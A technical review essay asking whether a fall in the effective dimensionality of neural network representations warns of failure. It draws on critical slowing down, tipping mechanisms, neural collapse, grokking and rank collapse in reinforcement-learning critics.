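In *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions*, Chen, O'Dea and colleagues (2019) proved that the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix grows much larger than all the others as the slowest recovery rate approaches zero relative to the rest. They therefore proposed two warning signs, the largest eigenvalue and its share of the total variance. They applied both to simulated landscapes of 400 linked patches, with models of harvesting, lake nutrients and underwater vegetation. *Early warnings for multi-stage transitions in dynamics on networks* also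 uses the largest covariance eigenvalue, computed from 250 samples of a network's activity.

The second of these signs, the largest eigenvalue's share, equals 1 divided by the stable rank, so ecologists who watch for a dominant eigenvalue are watching for a fall in effective dimensionality. If the share rises from 10% to 50%, the stable rank falls from 10 to 2.

Critical slowing down is the best theoretical support for contraction as an early warning, but it assumes that fluctuations are small, random disturbances are not concentrated in one place, and the resting state loses its stability gradually. If the system is about to start oscillating, the variance grows in two directions together, and effective dimensionality falls towards about 2 instead of 1.

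### One ratio, opposite causes

Effective dimensionality can also shrink without any slowing down. Suppose a system has ten independent modes, each with a recovery rate of 1 and noise that gives it a variance of 1. Its participation ratio and total variance are then both 10.

If one mode slows until its variance is 10, the total variance rises to 19 and the participation ratio falls to 19²/109, or 3.31. If nine modes instead recover ten times as fast, their variances drop to 0.1, the total falls to 1.9, and the participation ratio is 1.9²/1.09, which is again 3.31. The second spectrum is the first divided by ten, and the participation ratio, effective rank and stable rank all ignore overall scale.

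A change in the noise can also change the variances, even if every recovery rate stays the same. The autocorrelation in the table is the average over the ten modes at an interval of 1, weighted by each mode's variance.

| Change | Participation ratio | Total variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0.37 |
| One mode slows | 3.31 | 19 | 0.65 |
| Nine modes stiffen | 3.31 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
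| One mode gets ten times the noise variance | 3.31 | 19 | 0.37 |
| Nine modes get a tenth of the noise variance | 3.31 | 1.9 | 0.37 |

Only the first of these four changes involves a loss of stability, but the participation ratio cannot tell them apart. Total variance distinguishes growth from shrinkage, and autocorrelation shows whether the recovery rates have changed. The change in the last row resembles what happens, harmlessly, when a language model reads a long table of similar rows.

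An alarm based on contraction alone leaves out total variance and autocorrelation, which take little extra computation to measure. The total variance is the trace of the covariance matrix, which a windowed participation ratio already uses, and the autocorrelation needs only the products of activations at nearby steps.

### Three ways to tip

The derivation assumes a particular kind of failure. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, distinguish three mechanisms, and slowing down is a reliable warning sign mainly for the first.

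In bifurcation-induced tipping, conditions change slowly until the resting state becomes unstable or disappears. This is the case in which recovery slows beforehand.

In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push the system out of a state that is still stable. A hard knock sends the marble out of the bowl, so its recovery rate need not change beforehand.

Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. Fang and colleagues illustrate it with a simple climate model whose settings move between the same two end points at different speeds. The critical speed is about 0.175. At 0.16 the temperature follows the moving resting state, but at 0.18 it tips, even though a stable state exists throughout.

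Even for the first mechanism, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen explain that the noise must vary much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than conditions change. Otherwise a rolling window mixes fluctuations around several different resting states. As the system nears the threshold, noise is also likely to push it over sooner, possibly before a window holds enough data to show the trend. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, add that the classical indicators tend to fail on short records and when the noise is correlated over time.

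### Signals that hide or reverse

A system can be slowing down without any visible sign of it in the measurements. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen consider an observer who records a mixture of the critical direction and a stable one. The recorded variance is then

σ_X² / (4√|λ|) + σ_Y² / 2β

where σ_X and σ_Y are the noise strengths of the two directions as they appear in the recording, and β is the stable direction's recovery rate. Only the first term grows as λ approaches zero.

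A large second term can delay an alarm until it is useless. Suppose β is 1 and the alarm goes off when the variance has risen 50% from its value at a distance of 0.5 from the threshold. Without the stable direction, it goes off at a distance of 0.22. With equal noise in both directions it goes off at 0.10, and with ten times as much noise in the stable direction it goes off at 0.0001. An observer who mistakes the mixture for the critical direction will also overestimate the remaining distance. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal does not rule out an approaching transition.

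Whether a warning appears also depends on which variable is measured. Negahbani, Steyn-Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?*, re-examined a fisheries model in which an earlier study had found no warning in two of three populations. One was the adult prey, which does not jump at the transition, so there was no reason to expect a signal in it. The other was the predators, whose variance did rise, but only very close to the threshold. In a neural network, the equivalent choice is which layer or units to record.

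Recording every unit helps, because the covariance matrix can reveal the slow direction, but strong stable directions can still distort a measure of effective dimensionality. For example, if a system has one stable mode with a variance of 100 and nine modes with a variance of 1, its participation ratio is 1.19. If one of the nine slows until its variance reaches 50, the ratio rises to 2.00. The ratio peaks when that variance is about 93 and falls below its starting value only when the variance exceeds about 1,150. Effective dimensionality can therefore rise at first as a system approaches a tipping point, so an alarm triggered by a fall would go off late.

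Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also studied systems with inertia, whose motion carries on after a push. The variance of the position grows near the threshold, while the variance of the velocity stays constant, so someone who records only step-to-step changes can miss the warning. When friction is strong, the autocorrelation of the position is close to 1 from the start, so it can rise only slightly. When the noise is correlated over time, the variance grows faster, but the autocorrelation is also stronger, so reliable estimates need longer windows.

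The classical signs can even move in the opposite direction as a shift becomes more likely. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes a bowl that narrows while its rim stays at the same height. The steeper walls return the marble faster, so variance and autocorrelation both fall, but the rim is also closer. Halving the bowl's width quadruples the recovery rate and cuts both the variance and the typical time before the marble escapes to a quarter.

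One study simulated a population that loses territory to a competitor and dies out if its numbers fall too low. Variance and autocorrelation dropped by more than half as the risk of collapse grew. All 5,000 simulated populations had collapsed by time 871. An observer who expected critical slowing down would have thought the population was becoming more stable.

A bowl that becomes deeper also gives faster recovery and smaller fluctuations, and in that case the risk does fall. In the ten-mode example, nine stiffening modes could therefore belong to an agent that has settled into a good solution or to one that a modest shock will soon knock off course. Total variance and autocorrelation narrow down the possible causes of a contraction, but without a model of the system, we can't tell from them whether it is dangerous.

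### Do abrupt collapses come without warning?

Some researchers doubt that slowing down can warn of collapse in AI systems at all. Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that systems that reinforce their own favourites collapse abruptly and that abrupt transitions of this kind give no slowing-down signal. In their model, a system chooses among N options with probabilities P(s). Each round raises these probabilities to a power α, rescales them, and mixes in a share β of evenly distributed choices:

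P′(s) = (1 − β) P(s)^α / Σ P(r)^α + β/N

For a language model trained on its own text, α represents 1 divided by the sampling temperature, and β represents the share of outside data. The even distribution is stable while α is below 1/(1 − β). With 50 options and β = 0.003, crossing that threshold drops the entropy from 3.91 to 1.18.

The first theorem in *Entropy Collapse* contradicts the claim about warnings. Near the even distribution, each round multiplies a small deviation by φ = (1 − β)α, which equals 1 at the threshold. If small random disturbances with variance σ² act in every round, φ is also the autocorrelation from one round to the next, and the variance of the deviation is σ²/(1 − φ²). With β = 0.003, this variance rises from about 5σ² at α = 0.9 to about 39σ² at α = 0.99, which is critical slowing down.

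Entropy would show the change only weakly, because it is at its maximum when the distribution is even, and small deviations lower it in proportion to their squares. The probabilities may still give a warning, which is a reason to monitor them directly.

The saddle-node (or fold) bifurcation is a counterexample to the general claim because it is abrupt and produces hysteresis, yet variance and autocorrelation rise beforehand. Truong and Truong themselves accept that fold bifurcations give this warning. Masuda shows that variance also diverges before a subcritical pitchfork bifurcation, another abrupt transition. Whether a signal comes first depends on whether the resting state loses its stability gradually, not on the size of the jump.

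Their model does suggest two better reasons why a warning might be missing. First, when they tested it on a small two-layer transformer with a 50-word vocabulary, both the diverse and the collapsed state were stable between 97% and 100% of the threshold, so a large enough shock could tip the system early. Second, they estimate that the settings in the original model-collapse experiments by Shumailov and colleagues were already 1.06 to 1.36 times the threshold. A system that starts beyond the threshold never approaches it from the stable side, so there is no slowing recovery to observe.

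### Do neural agents meet the conditions?

During training, the weights have an approximate resting state when the loss is near a minimum. In Prakash and colleagues' simplified network, each update with learning rate η multiplies the error along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so the recovery rate is about ηλ per update when ηλ is small. They found that curvature collapsed before networks stopped learning, which means that recovery became very slow.

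This does not imply contraction. Prakash and colleagues saw most of the curvature eigenvalues fall together, whereas the theory for ecosystems relies on a single direction slowing down. If all ten modes in the earlier example slowed equally, the participation ratio would stay at 10. The variance might not rise either, because a direction of weight space that barely affects the loss also receives little gradient noise. If σ² shrinks in proportion to a, then σ²/2a stays constant, and autocorrelation would be the only remaining sign. This argument also concerns the weights, whose fluctuations need not carry over to the activations in the same proportions.

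Training can also become unstable because the curvature is too high. When ηλ exceeds 2, each update overshoots the minimum by more than the original error. As ηλ approaches 2, the variance rises, but the autocorrelation from one update to the next falls towards −1. A warning rule based on rising autocorrelation would miss this failure.

Some training failures fit the assumption of slow change better than others. The collapse of Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant under constant friction could be a slow drift towards a tipping point. When the friction changed suddenly, the failures looked more like a response to rapid change, for which the theory does not predict a warning. A single bad batch of data would be a large shock. Normalisation layers are another difficulty because they rescale the activations, which can hide a rise in total variance while leaving the contraction visible.

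The conditions are much harder to meet in the middle of a task. An agent that makes progress keeps moving to new situations, so it has no obvious resting state to return to. Because the weights are fixed, the slowly changing condition would have to be something like the growing length of the text the model processes. Runs are also short. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, an estimate from 20 steps has a standard error of about 0.19, so a rise to 0.7 would be hard to detect.

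Researchers could avoid some of these problems by measuring recovery directly. In a simulator, they could move an object or corrupt a tool's output at different points in a run and count the steps the agent takes to recover. Longer recoveries later in the run would be better evidence of slowing down than a trend in a few dozen activations.

### A test on loss spikes

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, compared slowing-down indicators and a participation ratio on the same training runs. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The training loss in these runs sometimes spikes by a factor of ten or more. They chose their alarm rules on one set of runs, fixed the thresholds, and tested the rules on new runs containing 23 spikes. A warning counted if it came within the 500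 updates before a spike.

Their participation ratio measures how smoothly a single number, the logarithm of the loss, changes over time. It does not describe the network's activations. They took 20 consecutive values of this number as one vector, shifted by one update to get the next, and computed the covariance of these vectors over a window of 500 updates.

For such vectors, contraction and slowing down are nearly the same. If the series follows the noisy recovery model, the participation ratio of the 20-value vectors is 12.3 when the autocorrelation between consecutive values is 0.5, and 1.8 when it is 0.95. Roughness, another of their measures, is the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes divided by that of the series. For a steady series with autocorrelation r, it equals about √(2(1 − r)), so low roughness also means high autocorrelation.

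| Signal | Computed from | Spikes caught, of 23 | False alarms per 10,000 updates | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness | loss | 23 | 2.44 | 0.960 |
| Participation ratio | loss | 23 | 2.66 | 0.959 |
| Autocorrelation after removing the trend | weight size | 23 | 2.34 | 0.951 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | loss | 22 | 2.44 | 0.949 |
| Lowest recent loss | loss | 23 | 2.34 | 0.946 |

Low roughness triggered the alarm, which fits the idea that the loss changes more smoothly before a spike. But a rule based only on the lowest recent loss did about as well. The spikes may occur at a stage of training that can be identified from the level of the loss. If so, the smoothness would be a feature of that stage rather than evidence of an approaching tipping point. The participation ratio added nothing to the simpler signals.

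The roughness rule also gave about one false alarm for every spike it caught. The published rates imply about 94,000 scored updates, and therefore about 23 false alarms. A spike is not necessarily a failure, either. Karlov and Kravatskiy cite earlier work in which accuracy on new examples often improved at such spikes.

The same researchers give another reason for caution about inferring dynamics from the participation ratio of activations. They trained recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, to produce four tones that were either all part of a single repeating cycle or independent. The participation ratio across all hidden units averaged 5.3 for the single cycle and 5.8 for the independent tones, so the networks with one cycle used almost as many directions as those with four independent tones. The researchers also point out that training may pass through a region only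 once, whereas the theory behind their estimate of intrinsic dimension requires repeated visits.

### Self-organised criticality in language agents

The argument so far assumes that a system starts far from its threshold and moves towards it. Some systems may instead drive themselves to the threshold and stay there, which is called self-organised criticality. The standard example is a sandpile that grows grain by grain until it is just steep enough to slide. After that, each new grain may cause a slide of any size. Slide sizes follow a power law, so large slides are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. If language agents behaved like this, early warning would be difficult, because they would always be close to the threshold and the size of the next failure would be hard to foresee.

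Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, looked for this pattern in the errors of agents on long tasks. As in their earlier work, they compared the agent's picture of the world with the true state, and they called each unbroken stretch of large errors an avalanche. Longer puzzles allowed larger avalanches, and errors were correlated over time. When they put increasing stress on the agent in a 64-step puzzle, the level of added stress predicted collapse with an AUC of 0.979.

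Stress that arose naturally was far less informative. In simulated customer service for a shop, early stress predicted later errors with an AUC of 0.616. Task difficulty predicted them about as well, and adding stress as a second predictor helped only slightly. The strong result comes from an experiment in which the researchers set the stress themselves, so it shows that pressure can cause collapse, but not that an operator could predict a collapse in ordinary use.

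The avalanche sizes did not match an idealised sandpile either, since a power law with an upper cut-off and a lognormal distribution both fitted the customer-service data better than a pure power law. A simple model in which an agent switches randomly between a good and a bad state, and tends to stay in each, reproduced much of the clustering. Song and Cai conclude that their evidence does not support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

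One of Song and Cai's findings also counts against a tipping point. In household tasks, agents quickly abandoned incorrect beliefs, but they often abandoned correct ones too. A turbid lake stays turbid because its new state is stable, whereas these agents moved between weakly stable states, so an early mistake did not usually trap them. The study used only records of the agents' interactions and did not measure activations, so it remains open whether effective dimensionality falls before such an avalanche.

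## The view that contraction is a normal part of learning

Contraction can also be a sign that training is going well. To solve a task, a network has to ignore most of what distinguishes one input from another, so many deep learning researchers expect successful networks to use fewer directions as they learn. If they are right, an alarm based on falling effective dimensionality would often go off while an agent was mastering its task.

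### Discarding irrelevant variation

A network that tells cats from dogs receives photographs that differ in lighting, background and pose. None of these differences changes the answer, so the network can give all cats nearly the same features. The information bottleneck, a theory that Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, treats this as a trade-off. If X is the input, Y the correct answer and Z the representation, the best representation minimises

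I(Z; X) − β I(Z; Y)

where I is mutual information and β sets how much information about the answer is worth.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, show why discarding irrelevant variation helps on new inputs. They rescale the features so that the longest possible vector has length 1. Let v be the variance of one class around its mean, and m the distance from that mean to the boundary with another class, on the correct side. The probability of mistaking the first class for the second is then at most

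1 / (1 + m²/v)

With m = 0.3, this limit is 50% if v is 0.09, 10% if v is 0.01 and about 1% if v is 0.001. Sakamoto and Sato also show that the variance within classes can keep shrinking long after the network has fitted its training data, depending on the strength of weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

The bound concerns the amount of variation within a class, not the number of directions it occupies. But irrelevant variation usually spreads over many directions, so removing it tends to lower effective dimensionality too.

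### Neural collapse

The extreme case is neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge to a single point late in successful training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed it in image classifiers trained past the point where they classified essentially all their training images correctly. The class means also moved to equal distances from the overall mean and spread out as evenly as possible, until the cosine between any two of the C means was −1/(C − 1).

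In this arrangement, if the C classes are equally common, the remaining variance is spread evenly across C − 1 directions, so the effective dimensionality, measured by the participation ratio, is exactly C − 1. A 512-unit layer that sorts images into ten classes ends with a participation ratio of 9, and one that sorts them into two classes ends with a ratio of 1. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes neural collapse as provably optimal for standard supervised training objectives.

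Papyan and colleagues tested 21 combinations of network and data set. In 18 of them, accuracy on test images was higher at the end of training than when training error first neared zero. Accuracy fell in the other three, once from 65.0% to 62.4%, and the median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. For each combination, they kept the learning rate with the best final test result, which favours runs that improved late. A network can therefore perform well after neural collapse, but these results are weak evidence that the collapse itself improves performance.

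Neural collapse can also raise effective dimensionality. Suppose the variation within each of ten classes has already vanished, and the class means vary along nine directions, with a variance of 9 along one and 1 along each of the others. The participation ratio is then 3.2, and it rises to 9 as the means become evenly spaced.

A similar thing happens in agents that learn by imitation. In *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) trained networks to copy expert demonstrations from images. In Lunar Lander, a game with four possible actions, the visual features gathered into four clusters, one for each action. In two robot tasks with continuous movements, the features clustered by where the object had to go. The researchers divided these goals into eight classes by the signs of two shifts and one rotation.

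With fewer demonstrations, the clustering was weaker and the robots performed worse. When Qi and colleagues pretrained the vision network to encourage this clustering, a form of neural collapse, test performance improved by 10% to 35%. However, the features did not show neural collapse when the researchers grouped the samples automatically by similar actions, so the choice of classes mattered.

### Spectral entropy and grokking

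Contraction may even predict success. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, performs near chance on unseen examples for thousands of updates, and then quickly learns to get those right too. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tracked the effective dimensionality of activations throughout this process.

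They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. It saw 1,881 of the 9,409 possible pairs. Every 200 updates, they ran the same 512 training examples through the network and computed the covariance eigenvalues of its penultimate layer, which had 128 units. Their measure is the normalised spectral entropy

H = ln(effective rank) / ln D

where the effective rank is the version on eigenvalues and D is the number of units.

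All ten runs memorised the training pairs within about 500 updates and reached 99% accuracy on unseen pairs at update 14,360 on average. Over that time, H fell from about 0.78 to 0.609, equivalent to a drop in effective rank from about 44 to 19. A rule triggered by a drop in H of more than 0.05 within five measurements detected the fall before grokking in every run, by 1,020 updates on average.

The threshold of 0.609 that Truong and colleagues treat as critical is the average value of H at the moment of grokking. Individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. H fell steadily, so a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet crossed 0.609, although they report that every run crossed it before grokking. The threshold also varied by task, at 0.589 for multiplication and 0.655 for combining two reorderings of five objects, where the detection rule gave advance notice in only five of ten runs.

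They also used H to forecast how many updates remained:

remaining updates = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

The formula gives about 9,700 updates remaining before grokking at an entropy of 0.75 and 4,700 at 0.70. It explained 54% of the variation in the remaining time, and entropy was a far better predictor than the size of the weights. For a single run, though, the 95% interval was about 6,000 updates either way, so at an entropy of 0.70 grokking might be imminent or more than 10,000 updates away. The reported average error of 4.1% applies to forecasts made just before grokking. The reported average warning of 12,370 updates is counted from the first forecast within 20% of the true time, which can be identified only after the network has grokked.

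To test whether contraction causes grokking, Truong and colleagues mixed 10% of another example's activation vector into each vector before computing the loss. This delayed grokking from update 14,360 to update 19,420 on average. In 30 further runs, they also kept the size of the weights on its usual course, and 28 of those runs grokked, at update 22,664 on average.

The delay is weaker evidence than it seems. If the two examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the whole covariance matrix by 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, which leaves H unchanged. Mixing also makes the correct answer harder to read from each vector, which alone could slow learning. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that side effects on the gradients could explain part of the delay. They also report that mixing kept H from falling below the threshold, yet all ten mixed runs in the first experiment grokked. If H stayed above the threshold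 in each of those runs, crossing it is not necessary for grokking.

The paper's most important result for designing an alarm comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without the transformer's attention mechanism. Trained on a smaller version of the task, the MLP memorised the examples and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, a much larger contraction than in any of the transformers. But its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for all 80,000 updates.

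The directions that remained may explain the difference. Sums that wrap around at 97 repeat like the position of a clock hand, so waves are a natural way to describe them. In the transformer, the main directions of activation increasingly matched such waves as the entropy fell, but in the MLP they hardly matched at all.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, complicate both the timing and the causal claim. They measured the effective rank of weight matrices, not activations, in 29 transformers that grokked. The rank of the main matrix they followed fell fastest about 900 updates after accuracy on unseen pairs had reached 95%. The decline began earlier, but in 28 of the 29 runs it began only after that accuracy had reached 10%. Seven networks that memorised without grokking also contracted, but by 15–23%, compared with 60% in those that grokked.

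If low rank caused grokking, imposing it in advance should make grokking happen earlier. Mehendale and Chopra limited the same matrix to 32 directions, well above the 13 that the final solution needed. The networks grokked at update 14,350 on average, against 14,100 for a control without the limit, and tighter limits made grokking less reliable. Mehendale and Chopra call compression a signature of grokking rather than its cause. MLPs did grok in their experiments, so Truong and colleagues' MLP may have failed as much because of its training settings as because of its architecture.

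Activations can contract at a different time from weights, so these results are consistent with the earlier fall in H, but they suggest that the fall may give little advance notice. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, accuracy on unseen pairs was already about 60% some 900 updates before it reached 95%. If the same was true of Truong and colleagues' runs, an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the change about as early as their detection rule did.

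### Low-dimensional reasoning paths

The hidden states of language models that reason well also follow low-dimensional paths. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, recorded the last token's hidden state at every step while models from four families answered general questions. The local intrinsic dimension of the paths dropped from layer to layer, often to below ten, although the layers are thousands of units wide. By contrast, the vectors that represent the vocabulary filled nearly all the available dimensions. *Chaos in reason* found a similar contrast within one model, where first-layer states resembled random vectors.

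These falls in dimensionality occur across layers, but an early warning would depend on a fall over time. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) found that intrinsic dimension stayed constant from one reasoning step to the next.

These low values describe local intrinsic dimension, not effective dimensionality. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) measured a local dimension of roughly 20 to 25 in the reasoning paths of two Llama models, but needed hundreds of directions to explain 95% of the variance. For legal questions, the number of directions fell from 501 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 274 in the 70-billion-parameter model. It barely changed for science (237 and 235) and was 501 in both models for mathematics. The three identical values of 501 suggest a ceiling in the calculation, which could hide a change in mathematics.

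Ma and colleagues found that models with lower-dimensional paths often reasoned no better than others, and sometimes reasoned worse. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that faithful and unfaithful reasoning both used far fewer dimensions than the layer has, but concentrated in different ways.

Ma and colleagues therefore added a second quantity, information volume, which grows with the spread of the path:

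V = ½ ln det(I + (D/T) ZZᵀ)

Here Z holds the centred hidden states, T is the number of steps and D is the layer's width. Their final score rises with volume and vocabulary variety and falls with intrinsic dimension. Computing it requires no correct answers, and its rank correlation with benchmark results exceeded 0.9. But the volume also depends on the layer's width and the size of the activations, so part of the correlation may come from larger models being both wider and more capable. Ma and colleagues used the score to rank different models, not to tell a failing run from a successful one.

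### Dimension as a number of trainable parameters

*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimensionality as the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model reaches a set accuracy on its training problems. This measure does not involve activations, so the paper does not supply the missing link between lower-dimensional internal representations and better reasoning.

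They rewrote the solutions to a set of school mathematics problems in 14 styles, such as a bare answer, a short explanation or a computer program. For each style, they fine-tuned the same model many times with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so its rank r controls the number of trainable parameters:

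parameters = 2 × (number of corrected matrices) × (model width) × r

The target was 90% of the best training accuracy that any style achieved after one pass through the data without a tight limit on parameters. For Gemma-3 4B, this was 63%. Solutions written as programs and then executed needed 1.5 million parameters to reach it, while bare answers needed 5.2 billion. Styles that needed fewer parameters generally led to higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for this model and 0.75 for a smaller one.

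This is good evidence that clear reasoning makes a task easier to learn. But the number describes a model and a training set together, and each value takes many training runs to find. It cannot fall in the middle of a task, and a low value does not imply that the model's hidden states use few directions.

### Useful and harmful contraction

Researchers who treat contraction as a warning can accept all these findings and still argue that two different processes lower effective dimensionality. Contraction is useful when it discards only distinctions the task does not need, and harmful when it loses some that the task does need.

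The same contraction can be both useful and harmful. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of an image network trained on 100 classes. Layers with stronger neural collapse were better at recognising that an image belonged to none of those classes (a correlation of 0.77). They were worse as a basis for learning new classes (−0.60), because they had discarded differences that the old classes did not require. Likewise, contraction that is harmless in an agent's present task could become harmful when the task changes, as Joudaki and colleagues argue.

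### Telling them apart without labels

A small example shows whether an alarm can separate useful from harmful contraction without labels or a measure of performance. A robot meets an obstacle on its left or right and must steer to the other side. The wall behind the obstacle is red or blue, which doesn't affect where the robot should steer. All four situations are equally common. At first the robot's network records both the obstacle's side and the wall's color, each as −1 or +1 along its own direction, and the participation ratio is 2. The representation then contracts in one of two ways.

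| Situation | Correct action | Before | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle left, red wall | steer right | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| obstacle left, blue wall | steer right | (−1, +1) | −1 | +1 |
| obstacle right, red wall | steer left | (+1, −1) | +1 | −1 |
| obstacle right, blue wall | steer left | (+1, +1) | +1 | +1 |

Both representations have a participation ratio of 1 and a variance of 1. A keeps which side the obstacle is on, so the robot can always steer correctly. A is an example of neural collapse with two classes. B keeps the colour of the wall, so no rule that uses only B can be right more than half the time.

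A and B each consist of two vectors at −1 and two at +1, so any score computed only from the set of activation vectors must be the same for both. Such scores include spectral entropy, local intrinsic dimension and information volume. If the robot instead had to steer by the colour of the wall, B would become the useful representation and A the harmful one, although no activation had changed. A score that correctly classified a representation as useful or harmful in one task would therefore misclassify it in the other.

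The difference is obvious with labels. Sakamoto and Sato's bound on the error is 0 for A, because situations that call for the same action have identical features, and 1 for B, which guarantees nothing. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves the related general result that, without assumptions about the classifier or how the data have changed, no method can estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data in every case.

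The network's outputs add some information. Mehendale and Chopra find the smallest number of directions in a weight matrix needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values. This measure requires no labels and can show whether the network uses a direction, but not whether it should use it. A robot with representation B might confidently steer left at every red wall and right at every blue one. Its outputs would depend on its single direction as strongly as those of a robot with A.

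An operator could add an assumption, for instance that an earlier copy of the agent usually chose well, and have the monitor check whether situations in which that copy took different actions still have different features. In the example, this check would accept A and reject B. But it uses the earlier copy's actions as labels, so it could be wrong wherever that copy made mistakes or the task has since changed.

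## Does contraction come before failure, and does it cause it?

A contraction in effective dimensionality can reliably precede an agent's failure without causing it. In that case, an operator can still use the contraction to trigger an alarm, but raising the agent's effective dimensionality will not prevent the failure.

### Four possible relations

Contraction may cause failure by merging states that require different actions. The two may instead share a cause, as when exploding prediction targets damage both the features and the value estimates. Failure may also cause contraction. For example, a robot that always falls over early sees few situations, and its features adapt to those few. Or contraction may be harmless. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) describes an image classifier that reached 90.35% accuracy despite a stable rank of at most 1.19. Its effective rank on singular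 values was at least 10.4, so it had kept far more structure than the stable rank suggested.

| Relation | If someone prevents only the contraction | Can contraction warn of the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction causes failure | failure becomes rarer | yes, if it starts early enough |
| Both share a cause | failure still happens | yes, if the features react first |
| Failure causes contraction | failure still happens | no |
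| Contraction is harmless | nothing improves | no |

If performance drops before the representation contracts, the contraction did not cause the drop and gives no warning of it, as with most of the PPO critics on Atari. If contraction comes first, it may have caused the drop, or something else may have caused both and affected the features before the reward.

The apparent order also depends on how noisy each measurement is. Suppose two signals start to change at the same moment, each by one unit per measurement, and an alarm goes off when a signal has moved by three standard deviations of its noise. If that standard deviation is one unit for one signal and three for the other, the alarm goes off after three measurements for the less noisy signal and after nine for the noisier one.

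An experiment that changed only effective dimensionality would show whether contraction causes failure. No setting in a neural network does that, so the strength of the causal evidence depends on what else each treatment changed.

Causation can also run both ways. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added noise to what agents observed. When agents were learning to make a four-legged robot run, the noise sped up plasticity loss, which then held back learning further. But agents with only mild plasticity loss also often failed under heavy noise, so plasticity loss was one of several causes of failure.

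### Rank and value estimates in 612 training runs

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They studied Soft Actor-Critic, which trains one actor and two critics. It learns from stored experience, so developers can make several weight updates for every step the robot takes. The extra updates reduce the data needed but make the critics less stable.

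The study covers 612 runs on five simulated robots, including some with a related method, TD3. Of these, 67 replay or extend other runs. The critics were deliberately fragile, with two layers of 2,048 units and no normalisation. A run failed if it diverged, meaning that a guard stopped training because a critic's loss exceeded 10⁸ or the average magnitude of its value estimates exceeded 10⁶. This differs from a fall in reward. Of 64 runs with Walker2d, a two-legged robot, 31 diverged within 80,000 steps, but only one lost more than half its best return.

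A critic can contract sharply without failing, as happened with HalfCheetah, another of the robots. With 16 updates per step, the median effective rank (on singular values) of its critics fell from 415 to 120 as learning began, and about 78% of their units became dormant. No critic diverged, and the median return still rose, from 24.5 between steps 20,000 and 30,000 to 425.5 at step 60,000.

The collapse may still have limited the robot's performance. In six matched pairs of runs, reinitialising the critics every 8,000 steps raised the median return at step 60,000 from 505.5 to 1,228.8. A reset also replaces the weights, value estimates and optimiser state, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the higher rank.

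Much of the fall in rank happens as soon as learning begins, so Bu and colleagues also measured the drop from the highest rank after that point.

| Robot and updates per step | Drop from untrained critic | Drop after learning began | Dormant units | Diverged by step 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 16 | 69% | 5% | 78% | 0 of 32 |
| Walker2d, 4 | 74% | 24% | 82% | 0 of 32 |
| Walker2d, 16 | 85% | 43% | 82% | 10 of 10 |
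| Ant, 4 | 97% | 90% | 51% | 0 of 32 |
| Ant, 16 | over 99% | 95% | 51% | 8 of 8 |

An alarm based on the rank of HalfCheetah's critics would go off in every run if it measured the drop from their untrained state, but in none if it measured the drop from the peak after learning began. No single threshold works for all the robots, though, because at four updates per step the critics of Ant, a four-legged robot, lost 90% of their rank but had not diverged by step 30,000.

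For Walker2d and Ant at four updates per step, some runs diverged by step 80,000, while others with the same settings but different random seeds did not. Bu and colleagues tested which measurements at step 15,000 could distinguish the two groups, scoring each run with a classifier fitted to the other runs. They also tested rules for stopping diverging runs early, counting the steps saved and subtracting 80,000 for each run stopped that would not have diverged.

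| Measure at step 15,000 | AUC, Walker2d | AUC, Ant | Steps saved, Walker2d | Steps saved, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 | 444,000 | 247,000 |
| Rank drop after learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 | 438,000 | 151,000 |
| Dormant fraction | 0.38 | 0.37 | −261,000 | −80,000 |

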